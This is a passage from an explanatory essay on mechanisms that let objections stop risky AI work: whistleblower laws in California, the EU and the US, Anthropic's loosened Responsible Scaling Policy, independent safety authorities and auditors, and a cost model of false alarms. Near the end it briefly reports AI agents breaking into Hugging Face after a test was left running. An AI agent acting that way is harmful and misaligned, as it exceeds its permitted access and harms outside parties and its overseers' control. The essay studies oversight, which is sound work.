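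The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53, though an employee who sues can also win damages. It is too early to say how people have used the law, because their reports are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about the reports every year, beginning in January 2027. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

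The EU's channel is open to more people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, officials can assess a concern even if it doesn't describe a violation of the law. That suits early warnings better than California's threshold. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that protection against retaliation covers AI Act reports only from 2 August 2026, so for about eight months before then people had to rely on secrecy alone. The Commission's description of the tool gives no figures on its use.

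The United States had no federal whistleblower law for AI workers when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and in June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring them to wait for a catastrophe.

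Employees also need to know how their own company handles reports. In July 2025, a coalition of whistleblowing and AI groups asked labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how well they worked. Of the six companies the coalition looked at, only OpenAI had published its policy, and only after the controversy over its exit agreements. None had published the figures. One insider said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure, since asking suggests that you have something to report. Publishing the policy lets employees read the procedure without having to ask, and it costs almost nothing.

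Anthropic has since published at least the main rules for reporting violations of its scaling policy. The policy says staff can report anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. The company also promises to update the board quarterly on such reports and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Only figures on reports and their outcomes would show whether staff trust these procedural promises.

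### Limits that a company sets for itself

A limit set in advance can stop work without anyone having to object. If the heater company decides in January that two scorched casings in 100 will halt production, the engineer who finds the second one in March only has to follow the rule, and those who want to continue have to argue for changing it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of limits like this. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's earlier commitment to pause development if it could not meet the requirements. Anthropic's changelog for 2024 also mentions a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

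The limits seem to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the limits had pushed it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using stricter safeguards in May 2025, and in some cases it applied them even though it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. That put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model, although this is the company's own account.

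Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and loosened the limits. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest requirements are now in the second group, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gave several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
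- The thresholds were more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't enough to show that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. A RAND report had described the strongest level of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible".

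Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. It changed the structure openly and before its models had reached those levels. At NASA, by contrast, the accepted limit on O-ring damage rose after the damage had exceeded it.

But the new policy doesn't cover the situation that worries people most, when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, only when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Anthropic later postponed a training run even though no rule required it to, but its staff can't count on leaders making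 that choice again.

In return, the policy requires more explanation. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with other developers, its board and a separate oversight trust have to approve. In some cases an outside reviewer must also publish an assessment. These requirements give critics more to argue with, but publishing a case for continuing doesn't set a point at which Anthropic must stop.

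Looser limits also leave employees with less to report. An employee can report that her company has broken a commitment, but if the company has only missed a goal, there may be no violation. SB 53 creates a similar difficulty. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which gives voluntary limits some legal force, but a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate document for that law. It had also revised its scaling policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

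### Someone else with the power to say no

A company is less likely to relax a limit if the person who enforces it isn't responsible for the schedule. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board told NASA to create an independent technical authority. Its engineers would control the technical requirements and every exception to them, and headquarters would fund it instead of the shuttle program. Program managers would then need permission from someone whose career didn't depend on the launch date before flying with a known fault.

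The next two flights were a partial test. In July 2005, Discovery's tank shed a large piece of foam that missed the shuttle, and NASA suspended flights for almost a year. Before the next launch, in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, but that is only weak evidence that Griffin was right.

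The reform had made a clear difference since the night before Challenger's launch. Two senior officials put their objection on record, the person at the top heard it directly, and everyone knew who had accepted the risk. The objectors could still be overruled, however. Such a system also costs money, because an organization must pay experts who understand the project well enough to challenge it but don't work on it.

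AI labs may soon have more outsiders checking their work. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies made in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

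An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy, as did the Boeing employees who approved planes on the FAA's behalf. Anthropic tries to limit this problem through its policy for reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company and whose income shouldn't depend entirely on it and similar companies. Confidentiality can also keep reviewers from objecting publicly, so the policy lets them publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they keep its secrets.

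Outsiders also need enough access to find problems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for a risk assessment published in May 2026, so labs can share such access when they choose. For serious incidents, METR also wants to interview staff and read complete records of what the agents did. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is too slow when someone must decide immediately whether to stop a running test.

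A bill in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model. Because the government would pay the evaluators, they would have no company shares or promotions at stake when they objected. However, most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, and the evaluators might still come to share the views of the people they work beside.

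### How many false alarms are too many

Cheaper objections will bring more false alarms, and this is the main argument against many of these remedies. How many a company should tolerate depends on what a pause costs and what it prevents. Suppose a pause costs *C*, the disaster would cost *L*, and pausing prevents a share *m* of that loss. Pausing after every alarm is worthwhile as long as the share of alarms that are real is above

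*C* / (*m* × *L*)

In the heater company's case, a pause costs $1 million and a disaster costs $100 million. If a pause always prevents the disaster, pausing is worthwhile unless more than 99% of alarms are false. If a pause works only half the time, the limit is 98%.

However, the average can hide the effect of a reform. Suppose the company used to get ten alarms a year, two of them real, and a new hotline adds 200 a year, one of them real. About 1.4% of all alarms are now real, which is still above the 1% needed to justify pausing. But pausing for the 200 extra alarms costs $200 million and prevents only one $100 million disaster, so the company should not pause for every one of them.

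The company should not close the hotline either, because it can check an alarm before pausing. Suppose running ten more heaters overnight costs $50,000, clears 90% of the false alarms and misses 5% of the real ones. Checking all 200 alarms costs $10 million, and pausing for the 21 or so that remain costs about $21 million. The company spends about $31 million to prevent an expected loss of $95 million. Checking first works only if the danger can wait overnight. If an AI agent may be breaking into another company, it makes more sense to pause first and check afterwards, as OpenAI's new rule requires when staff can't quickly rule out a severe alert.

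Competition changes the answer by changing *m*. If a rival would soon sell an equally dangerous heater to the same customers, a pause might prevent only 2% of the loss, and the company should pause only if at least half of its alarms are real. Anthropic made a similar argument for loosening its policy. The argument has some force for dangers that any lab would create by releasing a powerful model, but much less for accidents in a lab's own systems. If OpenAI had stopped its test on 27 June, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face two weeks later, whatever its rivals were doing.
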